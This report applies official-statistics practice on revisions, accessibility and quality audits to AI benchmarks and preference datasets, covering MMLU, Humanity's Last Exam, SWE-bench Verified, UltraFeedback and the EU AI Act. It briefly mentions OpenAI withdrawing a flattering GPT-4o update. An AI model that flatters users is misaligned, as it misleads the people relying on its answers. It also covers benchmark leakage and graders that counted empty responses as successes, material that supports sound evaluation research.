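Statistical offices that publish quick first estimates have to replace them later, so they need rules for doing it openly. Eurostat adopted a general revision policy in 2023 and describes revision there as "a normal process". Ireland's Central Statistics Office, in *Guiding Principles*, lists the four indicators of the European Code that a revision policy should satisfy. The publisher of an AI benchmark could apply them like this:

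- Standard procedures (8.5): before release, state who can report a wrong answer, who decides, and how version numbers work.
- Advance notice (6.6): announce a major new version early enough for developers to score their models on both the old and the new one.
- Prompt, public correction (6.3): fix a wrong answer as soon as possible, and publish the old answer next to the new one.
- Analysis of past revisions (12.3): calculate how far scores moved, and find out how the errors got through.

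Statistical agencies schedule some revisions because better data arrive on a known timetable. They also make unscheduled revisions, for example when someone discovers that the agency used the wrong formula. Few AI benchmarks seem to have scheduled revisions, so almost any correction can look like an admission of failure.

### The US payroll revisions of 2025

The US payroll figures estimate how many jobs employers added or cut each month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they employ, and usually publishes a first estimate within three weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*. It revises the estimate in each of the next two months, mostly because some employers answer late. The Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026) also describes an annual "benchmark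 revision", which brings the estimate for March into line with a nearly complete count of jobs, the benchmark. The Bureau has made these annual revisions since 1935 (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

The Bureau's first estimate for May 2025 was a gain of 139,000 jobs, according to The Journalist's Resource. The Bureau raised the estimate to 144,000 a month later, then cut it to 19,000 on 1 August. On the same day it cut June's estimated gain from 147,000 to 14,000. The two cuts totalled 258,000 jobs, and the Bureau called the revisions "larger than normal" in its release, quoted in Calculated Risk's *July Employment Report* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Biggest Job Revisions Since 2020 Expose Pitfall of Economic Data* (2025) attributes them partly to seasonal adjustment and partly to low response rates.

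That day President Trump ordered the dismissal of the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He accused her of manipulating the data but gave no evidence (Axios, *Amid Trump orders to fire BLS commissioner, here's why jobs data revisions*, 2025). The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) notes that the commissioner has no role in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before release. Trump called the revisions a "major mistake", but they came on the usual schedule. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, told CBS News that revisions are "a feature, not a bug" (*How unusual are jobs numbers revisions?*).

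The first estimates still deserve criticism. A first estimate of 139,000 that was later revised to 19,000 wasn't much use to anyone who had to act on it in June. In September the Bureau also announced, as a preliminary result, that it had overestimated job growth in the year to March 2025 by 911,000 (KPAX's *BLS revises job numbers after overcounting 911,000 positions*). Revisions this large are good evidence that the first estimates were inaccurate, but very poor evidence that anyone manipulated them. Horrigan makes much the same distinction in *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning, but not for the reasons the administration gave*.

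AI developers face a milder version of the same pressure. A company that corrects a benchmark and lowers its own published score draws attention to the mistake, and it would usually face no consequences for staying silent. Silence is harder to justify if the publisher announces a revision policy before anyone knows which scores will fall.

### Wrong answers in well-known tests

MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, was for years the standard measure of a language model's general knowledge. Aryo Gema and colleagues had people recheck 5,700 of its questions for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, so flawed questions could account for much of the difference between their scores.

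Humanity's Last Exam was meant to replace such tests. It has 2,500 hard academic questions, and its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, accepted a question only if leading models failed it. This filter raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the journal version of the project's paper, reports over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which about 13,000 passed the filter. If 2% of the attempts had a wrong key and no model matched it, those roughly 1,400 questions would make up about 11% of the 13,000. Expert reviewers then had to catch them, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam"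 chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its own tools and a team of experts to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that they found published evidence against 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. The exam's organisers responded with their own audits. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) put expert disagreement at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count against a question, so the counting rule explains a good part of the gap between the organisers' figure and FutureHouse's. The organisers also ran a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting errors, and plan an updated version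 called HLE-Rolling.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation, and several models tried each question eight times. Internal experts then made the final decisions, passing 668 questions unchanged, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain.

Some of the 1,143 questions needed only a better explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so more than 668 questions had a correct key. The score changes give a rough estimate of how many corrections could affect scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions whose wording or key had changed, and 9.95 points on the whole text-only set. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up about 26% of the set. The same calculation gives 24–29% for the other six models.

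Some corrections are debatable. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. It asked how often the target accepts the draft's proposals when both are the same model. The original answer was "less than always", because rounding differs slightly between the two computations on real hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "always", which is right in theory, but the question's writer may have meant the hardware effect. Readers can dispute the change only because the team published its reasons.

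Smaller audits in 2026 found fewer faults. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong answer keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in two other exams. For *MisleadQA* (2026), six annotators checked 150 of 959 questions and found one fault. The annotators assumed that the source facts were correct, so they tested how the questions were built, not whether the answers were true. The researchers reported the faulty question but left it in the frozen release. This keeps published scores reproducible but falls short of the European Code, which requires errors to be corrected as well as publicized.

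| Questions | What counted as a fault | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Any error in the question or key | 6.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | Published evidence against the answer | 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects | Experts disagreed with the answer | 15.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only | Auditors changed the wording or key | About 26% |
| High-school statistics exam | Confirmed wrong key | 8% |
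| MisleadQA | Question not built as intended | 0.7% |

The shares measure different things, so they don't rank the tests by quality.

Auditors who start from the questions that models fail will mostly find errors that make scores too low, because errors that make scores too high are among the questions that models pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which a commenter quotes under *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, looked for both kinds in tests of AI agents. One test, τ-bench, counted some empty responses as successes, and its grading rules overstated performance by 38%. In another, OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken the grading program, so scores on one group of tasks were 28% too low. An audit meant to measure the net error in a score should therefore sample both passed and failed questions.

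### SWE-bench from 2023 to 2026

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a careful correction to the benchmark that didn't go far enough.

The original came out in 2023. Each problem pairs a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the fix that the project adopted. The model gets the report and the old code, and writes a change. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen, and the changed code has to pass them all. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, and others check that the rest of the software still works.

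Some SWE-bench tests rejected correct fixes, others passed or failed depending on the computer's set-up, and some issue reports were too vague. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. In August 2024 it released 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard part of model announcements.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of the 138:

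- In 49, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
- In 26, the tests were too wide. One problem came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the report described only one of them, and the tests checked all three.
- The other seven had various other faults.

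OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 had trouble with them, and found 82 faulty. That is 59.4% of the audited problems and 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share may be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. If no model could solve any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the report didn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the total progress over the six months.

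OpenAI looked for leaked solutions by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the report for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number. OpenAI doesn't say how many problems leaked, so the results show contamination but not how much it affected scores.

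Leaks and narrow tests make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can also reproduce the function name the tests expect. Suppose model A solves 400 of the 500 problems, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones, and model B solves 390, including 10 of the faulty ones. A leads by 80% to 78% on the full set, but B leads by 90.9% to 88.3% on the 418 problems that remain when the faulty ones are removed.

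On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers stop too. It suggested they use the public part of SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. OpenAI gave prompt public notice of the problem and explained its evidence in detail, but it did not issue a corrected edition, so 18 months of published scores have no revised versions. Developers could link old scores to new ones, as statistical offices do after a change of method, by rescoring old models without the 82 problems, provided they had kept the result for each problem.

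### Calculating revision statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first, second and third payroll estimates side by side, going back to January 1979. It also gives two averages for each year, which it explains in *Technical information*. The mean revision shows whether revisions tend to go up or down, and the mean absolute revision, which ignores the sign, shows how large they are. In 2012 the mean revision was +24,000 jobs and the mean absolute revision was 43,000, according to the bureau's *Revisions to jobs numbers*, so some revisions were downward, but upward ones outweighed them.

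The same statistics work for benchmark scores. Suppose a publisher corrects a test's answer key and rescores five models:

| Model | First score | Corrected score | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 74 | +3 |
| B | 68 | 69 | +1 |
| C | 64 | 70 | +6 |
| D | 60 | 61 | +1 |
| E | 55 | 58 | +3 |

The mean revision and the mean absolute revision are both 2.8 points because every score rose. If B and D had each lost a point instead, the mean revision would be +2.0, but the mean absolute revision would still be 2.8.

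Neither average shows that B and C changed places. B led C by four points, but C gained five more than B. If every model had gained 2.8 points, the order would not have changed. A publisher should therefore also report each model's revision and any changes in rank.

*HLE-Verified* lists enough scores to calculate the revision for seven models. After correction, their scores on the full text-only set rose by an average of 9.0 points, with increases ranging from 7.8 for Gemini 3 Pro to 11.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. No two models swapped places, though the correction broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. DeepSeek went from 5.1 points behind Qwen to 1.8 behind. The faulty version was therefore safe to use for ranking these models but not for measuring the gaps between them.

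There are two reasons for some caution about these gains. The auditors used models' answers as evidence, so where several models shared a mistake, a "correction" could have moved the answer key towards it. Experts made the final decision, which limits this risk. Alibaba also makes Qwen, which is a possible conflict of interest, though Qwen gained less than the average. The paper also reports DeepSeek's gain inconsistently, as 11.50 points in its table and 10.79 in its text.

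If only an answer key changes, anyone who saved the models' answers can mark them again with almost no work. But the models have to answer a question again if its wording changes, which may be impossible for a model that its developer has retired.

Revision figures can be low because nobody has looked for errors. A benchmark that nobody checks has a mean revision of zero, so it would look perfectly reliable in the European Code's sense however many wrong answers it contained.

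### Corrections to preference data

A new version number on a preference dataset often doesn't mean that errors were corrected. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 are new collections, not corrected versions of HelpSteer. Papers give totals of 169,352, 160,800 and 115,396 comparisons for HH-RLHF, all under the same name, and readers have to work out which parts of the data each total covers.

Many public datasets are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, which keeps a history of changes to each file. A researcher who notes the exact version can find it again, but the history doesn't necessarily show why a file changed. A program that requests a dataset by name normally gets the newest version, with no notice that it has changed. After a correction, two teams can therefore both report training on "UltraFeedback" but have used different labels.

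UltraFeedback was corrected after its release. In December 2023 its makers announced on the dataset's page that more than 2,000 answers had an overall score of 10, and that many of these should have had a 1. By then Hugging Face researchers had turned the original scores into preference pairs and used them to train Zephyr-7b, one of the 21 models that PRISM's participants later rated. Some of the worst answers had therefore entered the training data as preferred answers. When developers form every possible pair from four answers, one wrong score affects three of the six pairs.

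Correcting a source dataset doesn't correct the datasets derived from it. Someone has to know that the derived sets exist, find the affected records and publish a new version of each set. Finding the records is fairly easy if a derived set includes the version of its source and the original record numbers. Without that information, the only way is to match the text, which fails if anyone has edited it.

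Errors can also spread through models. Djuhera and colleagues chose records for UltraMix using a reward model trained on a mix that included UltraFeedback. A wrong label in a source dataset can therefore affect which records enter a later one, even if the mislabeled record is left out.

Withdrawing a dataset has the same weakness. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of photographs of faces, in 2019. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan documented in *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021) that researchers continued to use copies and derived versions of it. The publisher of a preference dataset can likewise stop distributing it but cannot recall the copies.

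### Models that have already learned the error

Critics could argue that revision policies suit statistics but not training data. A statistical office can replace a wrong figure with a right one, but a model trained on wrong labels keeps what it learned from them until someone retrains it.

The difference is real but smaller than it looks. Revising the estimate of May's job growth from 144,000 to 19,000 didn't undo any decision that a business or a central bank had already made. And a developer can keep the model from before preference training, fit a new reward model to the corrected labels and repeat only the later steps. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can also go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, but it can't do that for a model whose parameters other people have downloaded.

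Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on the kind of error. Repairing the 2.4% of HH-RLHF's training records that Song and colleagues identified as flawed raised accuracy by only half a point. Argilla, a labelling software company, rebuilt pairs from UltraFeedback's more detailed ratings and trained a model much like Zephyr on them. The model's benchmark scores were about the same as Zephyr's. Scattered errors in a large dataset may do little harm to average performance, though an average can hide damage on particular topics.

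Systematic errors matter more. In Chehbouni and colleagues' experiment, retraining GPT-2 without the records that mentioned certain identity groups cut its refusals of safe prompts by nearly a third. Documenting the fault in the data, however thoroughly, would not have lowered the refusal rate for people still using the original model.

Unlike a payroll revision, a correction notice for preference data needs to list the models trained on the faulty version. The publisher of a public dataset can't compile that list alone, because it doesn't know who downloaded the data. Developers would have to record the exact version of every dataset they use. They could then test whether a reported error affects their model's behaviour before deciding whether to retrain it.

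## Accessibility: what is published about how the data were made

Outsiders could find wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because its questions and answer key were public. Preference labels are harder to check, because a label alone shows almost nothing about how someone arrived at it. Anyone can download HH-RLHF, but each of its preference records contains only two versions of a conversation, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The record doesn't show who made the choice, when, or how strong the preference was.

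In the European Code's terms, HH-RLHF is accessible but only partly clear, because people can obtain it but can't fully interpret it. If a developer described its methods in detail but kept its labels private, readers would understand the data but couldn't check them.

### The metadata each check requires

| Quality dimension | Metadata needed | What users could then check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Full instructions, exact wording, screenshots, repeated and reworded items | Whether annotators understood "helpful" in the same way |
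| Accuracy: who is represented | Recruitment, pay, exclusions, annotators' characteristics | Whether the labels need reweighting |
| Accuracy: disagreement | Each person's label before aggregation, annotator identifiers | Whether disagreement comes from items or people |
| Coherence | Source of each label, order of the answers on screen | Whether swapping the answers changes the winner |
| Timeliness | Dates of answers and labels, model behind each answer, version of the instructions | Whether labels have drifted |
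| Revision | Record numbers and version numbers | Which derived datasets contain a wrong label |

An annotator identifier, which can be a random number, is probably the most useful item to publish for the effort it takes. Without it, users can't tell whether 10,000 labels came from 20 people or from 10,000, so they can't calculate the design effect. Vendors that pay by the task must already record who did each task, so a developer can usually ask for identifiers and dates after the work is done.

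Other features have to be part of the design from the start, because a publisher can't add them to a finished dataset. The validity tests proposed by Ghafouri and colleagues require items repeated in a later session, equivalent items in different wordings, a randomised order, and several items on the same concept along with data about the annotators.

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend that publishers release the annotators' instructions, including examples and test questions, and say whether social scientists or subject experts helped. They also suggest keeping paradata, which are records of the labeling process such as the time spent on each screen, the device used and mouse movements. A label given two seconds after a 900-word answer appeared is probably careless. But collecting paradata is also workplace surveillance, and a vendor could use the timings to cut a slow, careful annotator's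 pay.

### What four datasets supply

PRISM, PluriHarms (the most recent of the four, from 2026) and UltraFeedback all supply more detail per record than HH-RLHF:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | UltraFeedback | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Crowdworkers | 1,500 participants | GPT-4 | 100 annotators |
| Judgment in each record | Winner only | Score from 1 to 100 | Scores with written reasons | Score from 0 to 100 |
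| Annotator identifiers | No | Yes | One annotator, a model | Yes |
| Annotators' characteristics | Summary in the paper | Survey answers for each person | Not applicable | Traits of each person |
| Instructions | In the paper | In the paper | Prompts given to GPT-4 | In the paper |

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter call the HH-RLHF paper a particularly good example of openness about label collection. This is consistent with the table, because the paper describes the collection as a whole, while the public file omits the details of each judgment. For example, the paper reports how few people supplied most of the feedback, but the file doesn't show which labels came from the same person.

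Even the better-documented sets have gaps. Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms has planned repeats, and much of the doubt about the inconsistency rates that Ghafouri and colleagues report comes from this. UltraFeedback includes a model's written reason for each score, which human datasets lack, but that reason may not be what produced the score, and users can't ask the same model again once its developer has retired it.

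### Datasheets and later formats

Researchers have proposed standard forms for this information since 2018. That year Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet records why a dataset was made, what it contains, how the data were collected and cleaned, what the dataset is suitable for, and who maintains it. It also covers who collected the data and how they were paid. Also in 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for text datasets, which describe the people who wrote the text and the people who annotated it.

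Google researchers published two more formats in 2022. Data Cards are short, structured summaries for readers with different levels of expertise. CrowdWorkSheets, by Mark Díaz and colleagues, suit preference data best because they deal specifically with annotation. Their questions cover how the task was worded, how annotators were chosen and paid, which platform they used, and how the publisher handled disagreement among annotators.

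Publishers complete such forms much more often for popular datasets. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024). Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or popular publishers may have more staff to write it. A filled-in section can still be uninformative, for example if it contains only "annotated by trained contractors".

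The formats mostly describe a dataset as a whole, in the publisher's own words, so they can't replace annotator identifiers or individual labels. They are mainly useful for getting the publisher to consider questions it might otherwise have skipped, preferably before collection starts.

### What AI companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. The average score was 41. Companies earned 31% of the available points for disclosing how they acquired their data and 15% for disclosing the data's properties, such as size and mix of languages.

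Three of the indicators concern data that people create or label for the model: where the five largest sources are, what instructions the developer gives, and how the workers are treated. IBM earned all three points. xAI, Midjourney and Mistral earned none. OpenAI's o3 also earned none, according to the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which publishes the index. In an earlier edition of the index, Meta disclosed its instructions for creating data, but it didn't do so for Llama 4.

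Even a company with a full score wouldn't have published enough for anyone to audit its preference data. To earn the point on workers, a company must state their pay, their protections, and any country where at least a quarter of them are located, or say that it doesn't know. No indicator covers the number of annotators or how often they agreed.

The average fell from 58 in 2024, but this is a poor measure of how much companies changed, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. A statistical office would call this a break in the series. Falling participation is better evidence that companies became less transparent. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Companies that wrote their own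 reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could add information they had never published.

The index documents the quality of its own scoring. Two people separately scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 89.4% of them. Given how often companies earned points, that corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.75 to 0.8, which is higher than for most preference data.

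System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, have said little about human feedback. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4 lists "data provided by data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources of training data, and Anthropic names human feedback as one of several training techniques. OpenAI's card for o3 refers to information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Neither phrase shows how many people labelled the data or what instructions they received.

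According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, only Anthropic's wording earned the index's point for disclosing how the company acquires data. The scorers found OpenAI's wording too unclear. The two wordings are so similar that the point reveals little about either company's labels. Both models scored are several generations old, so newer model cards may differ. NVIDIA has been more open. Its report on Nemotron-Cascade 2 names the public preference dataset used in the RLHF stage.

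Outsiders have tried to work out who does the labelling. Silva studied this for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. Using only public sources, she found at least 30 firms that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, including 18 that supply Amazon. The list is probably incomplete, and it covers all kinds of data work, not just preference labels. Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which annotation services they had used.

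The vendor's identity affects data quality as well as working conditions. In 2024, Google ended its contract with Appen, whose workers had been training the model now called Gemini, and moved the work to new suppliers. In 2025, it announced that it would stop working with Scale AI after Meta decided to buy 49% of that company. If labels changed after either switch, the new annotators might be the reason, but checking this would require knowing which vendor supplied each label.

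### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission supplied a template for the summary in July 2025. According to the template's explanatory notice, the summary covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so it includes preference data. The template sorts data by source: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, web crawling, users, synthetic data and other sources.

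The template has no category for human feedback. A developer would probably report thumbs-up clicks as user data, model-made labels as synthetic data, and purchased comparisons as third-party data or under "other". The template doesn't require developers to disclose annotators' instructions, numbers, pay or rates of agreement, so a company could comply without giving readers any way to judge its preference labels. The summary doesn't cover test questions used only for evaluation.

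Early compliance was poor among the largest developers. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI by March 2026, though the duty to publish them had applied since August 2025. They graded five summaries from other developers, and four passed. The summary for Microsoft's Phi failed, while the one for Apertus, a Swiss open model, got top marks. They conclude that well-funded companies could easily do what Apertus did. They seem right about the effort involved, but an open-source project has fewer commercial secrets to protect than a company does.

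The Commission couldn't enforce the duty at that time. Penalties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Wan and colleagues expect the law to raise scores in later editions of the index, whose indicators they aligned with the template. Any such gain would mostly reflect companies naming their sources rather than documenting their labels.

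The Act also requires developers to keep more detailed technical documentation for regulators, though they don't have to publish it. EU law therefore already separates what the public can see from what an authority can inspect, as statistical offices do with their data.

### Reasons for keeping data closed

Companies most often object that disclosure would help competitors. Anthropic told the index's researchers that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. The objection is strong for prompts and detailed instructions, which reveal the weaknesses a developer is trying to fix. It is much weaker for the number of annotators or their rate of agreement. OpenAI published both for InstructGPT, and neither would have helped a rival much.

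IBM's full marks on data acquisition show that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but disclosing as much might do more commercial harm to OpenAI or Google. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may choose a supplier partly because they can see how it built its models.

Google gives a different reason for withholding details of its training data. It says that attackers who knew the sources could plant harmful material in them. An attacker might do this to preference data by signing up as an annotator. But keeping vendors secret offers limited protection when a researcher can identify 30 of them from public sources.

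Privacy is a better reason for restricting access to individual records. An annotator who rates answers on abortion, religion or drug use reveals personal views, and removing names often isn't enough to hide the annotator's identity. Suppose a dataset like PRISM listed each person's country, one of six age bands, one of three genders and one of four levels of education. Outside the UK and the US, about 900 people in 36 countries would be spread over 2,592 possible combinations, so many of them would have a combination no one else shared. A colleague who knew one of these people had taken part could find that person's ratings. Prompts that people write themselves are riskier, since they may mention a job, an illness or a town.

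Publishing an evaluation dataset risks its questions ending up in training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Keeping the test secret prevents this, but it also rules out outside checks of the answer key, like the one FutureHouse did on part of Humanity's Last Exam.

### Three levels of access

Statistical offices face similar conflicts because they promise confidentiality to the people and businesses that answer their surveys. They publish tables for everyone, license microdata (individual records with identifying details removed or blurred) to approved researchers, and keep the most sensitive records in secure research rooms. Researchers can analyse the data there but can't take copies away, and staff check the results before release. Eurostat offers all three levels of access.

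The same arrangement could work for preference data and tests:

| Level | Who gets access | Suitable material |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Instructions that aren't commercially sensitive, numbers of annotators and labels, agreement rates, recruitment and pay, model-made labels |
| Licensed | Researchers who agree not to identify anyone | Individual labels with random annotator numbers, broad age groups and regions, month of labelling |
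| Secure room | Approved researchers and auditors | Exact times, detailed characteristics, private users' prompts, commercial prompts, unpublished test questions |

UltraFeedback fits the public level because it has no human annotators whose views need protecting. PRISM is already public, and its participants agreed to take part in research. A company's preference data would mostly belong in the other two levels, with summary figures made public. Some companies would resist even this arrangement. At most two of the 13 companies in the transparency index earned the point for giving a named, financially independent party direct access to their training data.

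Blurring details limits what researchers can learn from the published data. If they can see only the month in which each label was made, they can study drift over a year but not whether annotators become careless late in a shift. If the publisher merges small groups to hide individuals, researchers can't use the published data to check whether a model serves those groups badly. Researchers who need that detail would have to use the secure room.

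Re-identification remains possible at every level, even from summary tables. Suppose one table shows that 20 annotators, who each gave the same number of labels, chose the longer answer 46% of the time. Another shows 45% for the 19 who are under 60. The one older annotator must then have chosen it 65% of the time (20 × 46 − 19 × 45 = 65). Neither table reveals this figure alone, so whoever approves new results has to compare them with everything already released.

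A vendor that knows who labelled what can still match random annotator numbers to names. Silva cites media reports that GlobalLogic workers who were improving Google's AI products lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. If annotators expect their employer to see an audit, they may give the answers they think the employer wants, and the audit would then make the labels less accurate. Statistical offices reduce this problem by using survey answers only for statistics, never for decisions about the person who gave them. A developer could write the same rule into its vendor contracts, though it would be hard to enforce across 18 vendors.

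## What an audit of one dataset would look like

Statistical offices check their figures during production and again afterwards. The United Nations handbook calls the first check monitoring and the second evaluation, which is slower and goes deeper. An AI developer could copy most of these checks when it collects preference data. Outsiders auditing a finished dataset can do much less, because many checks need metadata that the public files lack.

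### How statistical offices check quality

The statistical office monitors quality with a few standard indicators, such as response rates, sampling errors and the number of days before publication. It sets targets for the most important ones and tracks them during each production cycle. It also puts "quality gates" between stages, where work stops until someone has made a check. For example, interviewers don't start until a colleague has verified the sample, and the office doesn't end the survey until enough people have responded. A developer could likewise examine a vendor's first batch of labels before accepting a second.

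The team then evaluates its own work with a standard checklist, typically once a year. According to the handbook, people can be too close to a process to see its faults, so offices also bring in colleagues from other departments or outside experts. Users give feedback through satisfaction surveys and user councils.

The best-known outside checks are the European peer reviews, which assess whole statistical offices against the European Code of Practice. Four experts analyse a self-assessment questionnaire, visit the country and write recommendations, according to the European Statistical System's *General introduction to the ESS peer reviews*. Eurostat then publishes the report and the office's improvement plan, according to Istat's *Peer review 2021-2023*.

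An evaluation usually starts with the producer's own quality report, but that report can be poor. In Sweden, *The ASPIRE Review 2023* (Linacre, Penneck and Reedman, 2023) found that quality reports were often inadequate and somewhat out of date. *A Thirteenth Application of ASPIRE for Statistics Sweden* (Carey, Linacre and colleagues, 2025) criticized unsupported statements such as "we don't think it is a problem".

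### Statistics Sweden's scores

In 2011, after some incidents with official statistics, the Swedish government told Statistics Sweden to report annual numerical measures of the quality of its key statistics. The office had already stopped using a self-assessment questionnaire that didn't measure accuracy objectively. It worked with outside experts to develop a scoring system called ASPIRE, which it explains in *A System for Product Improvement, Review and Evaluation, ASPIRE* (2021).

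ASPIRE deals mainly with accuracy, which is harder for users to judge than the other dimensions. Under the original system, the team that produced a statistic rated itself from 1 to 10 on six criteria for each source of uncertainty, such as sampling or nonresponse. The criteria included the team's expertise, its compliance with standards and its plans for improvement. Outside reviewers then interviewed the team and could change the ratings, which the team could appeal.

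The score for each source is ten times the average of its six ratings. In the manual's example, the ratings for sampling are 5, 3, 3, 5, 1 and 2, which give a score of 32. Reviewers also judge whether each source has low, medium or high importance for overall accuracy, and give it a weight of 1, 2 or 3:

combined score = sum of (score × weight) / sum of weights

| Source of uncertainty | Score | Weight |
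|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32 | 2 |
| Frame coverage | 28 | 2 |
| Measurement | 40 | 2 |
| Nonresponse | 42 | 1 |
| Data processing | 43 | 1 |
| Model assumptions | 32 | 3 |
| Combined | 35 | |

These scores measure how well a team deals with errors, not how large the errors are. A team that has carefully studied a large error in its data could score higher than a team that has a small error and has never looked for it.

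Statistics Sweden has since simplified the system. Linacre and colleagues found that the discussions were valuable but that the scoring took more work than it was worth, and the government had stopped asking for the scores. It was also unclear how to score a team that had done everything listed for level 6 and some of level 8, but not two of the activities at level 4. Linacre and colleagues proposed four levels, with level 3 meaning fit for purpose.

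Carey and colleagues warn that even with four levels, the ratings are partly subjective, and that comparing different statistics by them isn't meaningful. Their advice was more useful than the ratings. For Sweden's quarterly economic statistics, they gave the team a 2 for how well it knew the accuracy it had achieved, and recommended that it take a sample of the businesses that hadn't replied and try intensively to find out whether they still existed.

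### The UK's indicators without scores

The UK Office for Statistics Regulation's *Spotlight on Quality* explains that reviewers report on the indicators most relevant to a particular set of statistics but don't rate the statistics against them. *The framework of indicators for ‘Spotlight on Quality’ assessments* lists all 50 indicators in four groups: resources and plans, data sources, methods, and quality assurance. Each indicator comes with questions for the producer, such as whether staff cuts have affected quality or whether revisions tend to go in one direction.

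A review ends in a list of required actions. The 2023 review of the UK's producer price indices listed eight (Office for Statistics Regulation, *Spotlight on Quality Producer Price Indices*). The regulator also accredits statistics that meet its code, which gives users a simpler signal. According to its *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026), suspensions and cancellations of accreditation have increased over the past two years.

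The producer price indices also show that such a review can miss errors. In November 2020 the Office for National Statistics introduced a better method for the indices but programmed it incorrectly. The 2023 review criticised the outdated production system but didn't find the mistake. One of the office's own analysts found it in February 2025, and the office suspended its monthly producer price bulletins from March while it corrected the figures (Heys, *Suspension of the accredited official statistics status for Producer Price Indices*; *Impact of correction to chain-linking methodology used in Producer Price Indices*, 2025). For the same reason, a developer that asks a vendor how it trains annotators still needs to check some of the labels.

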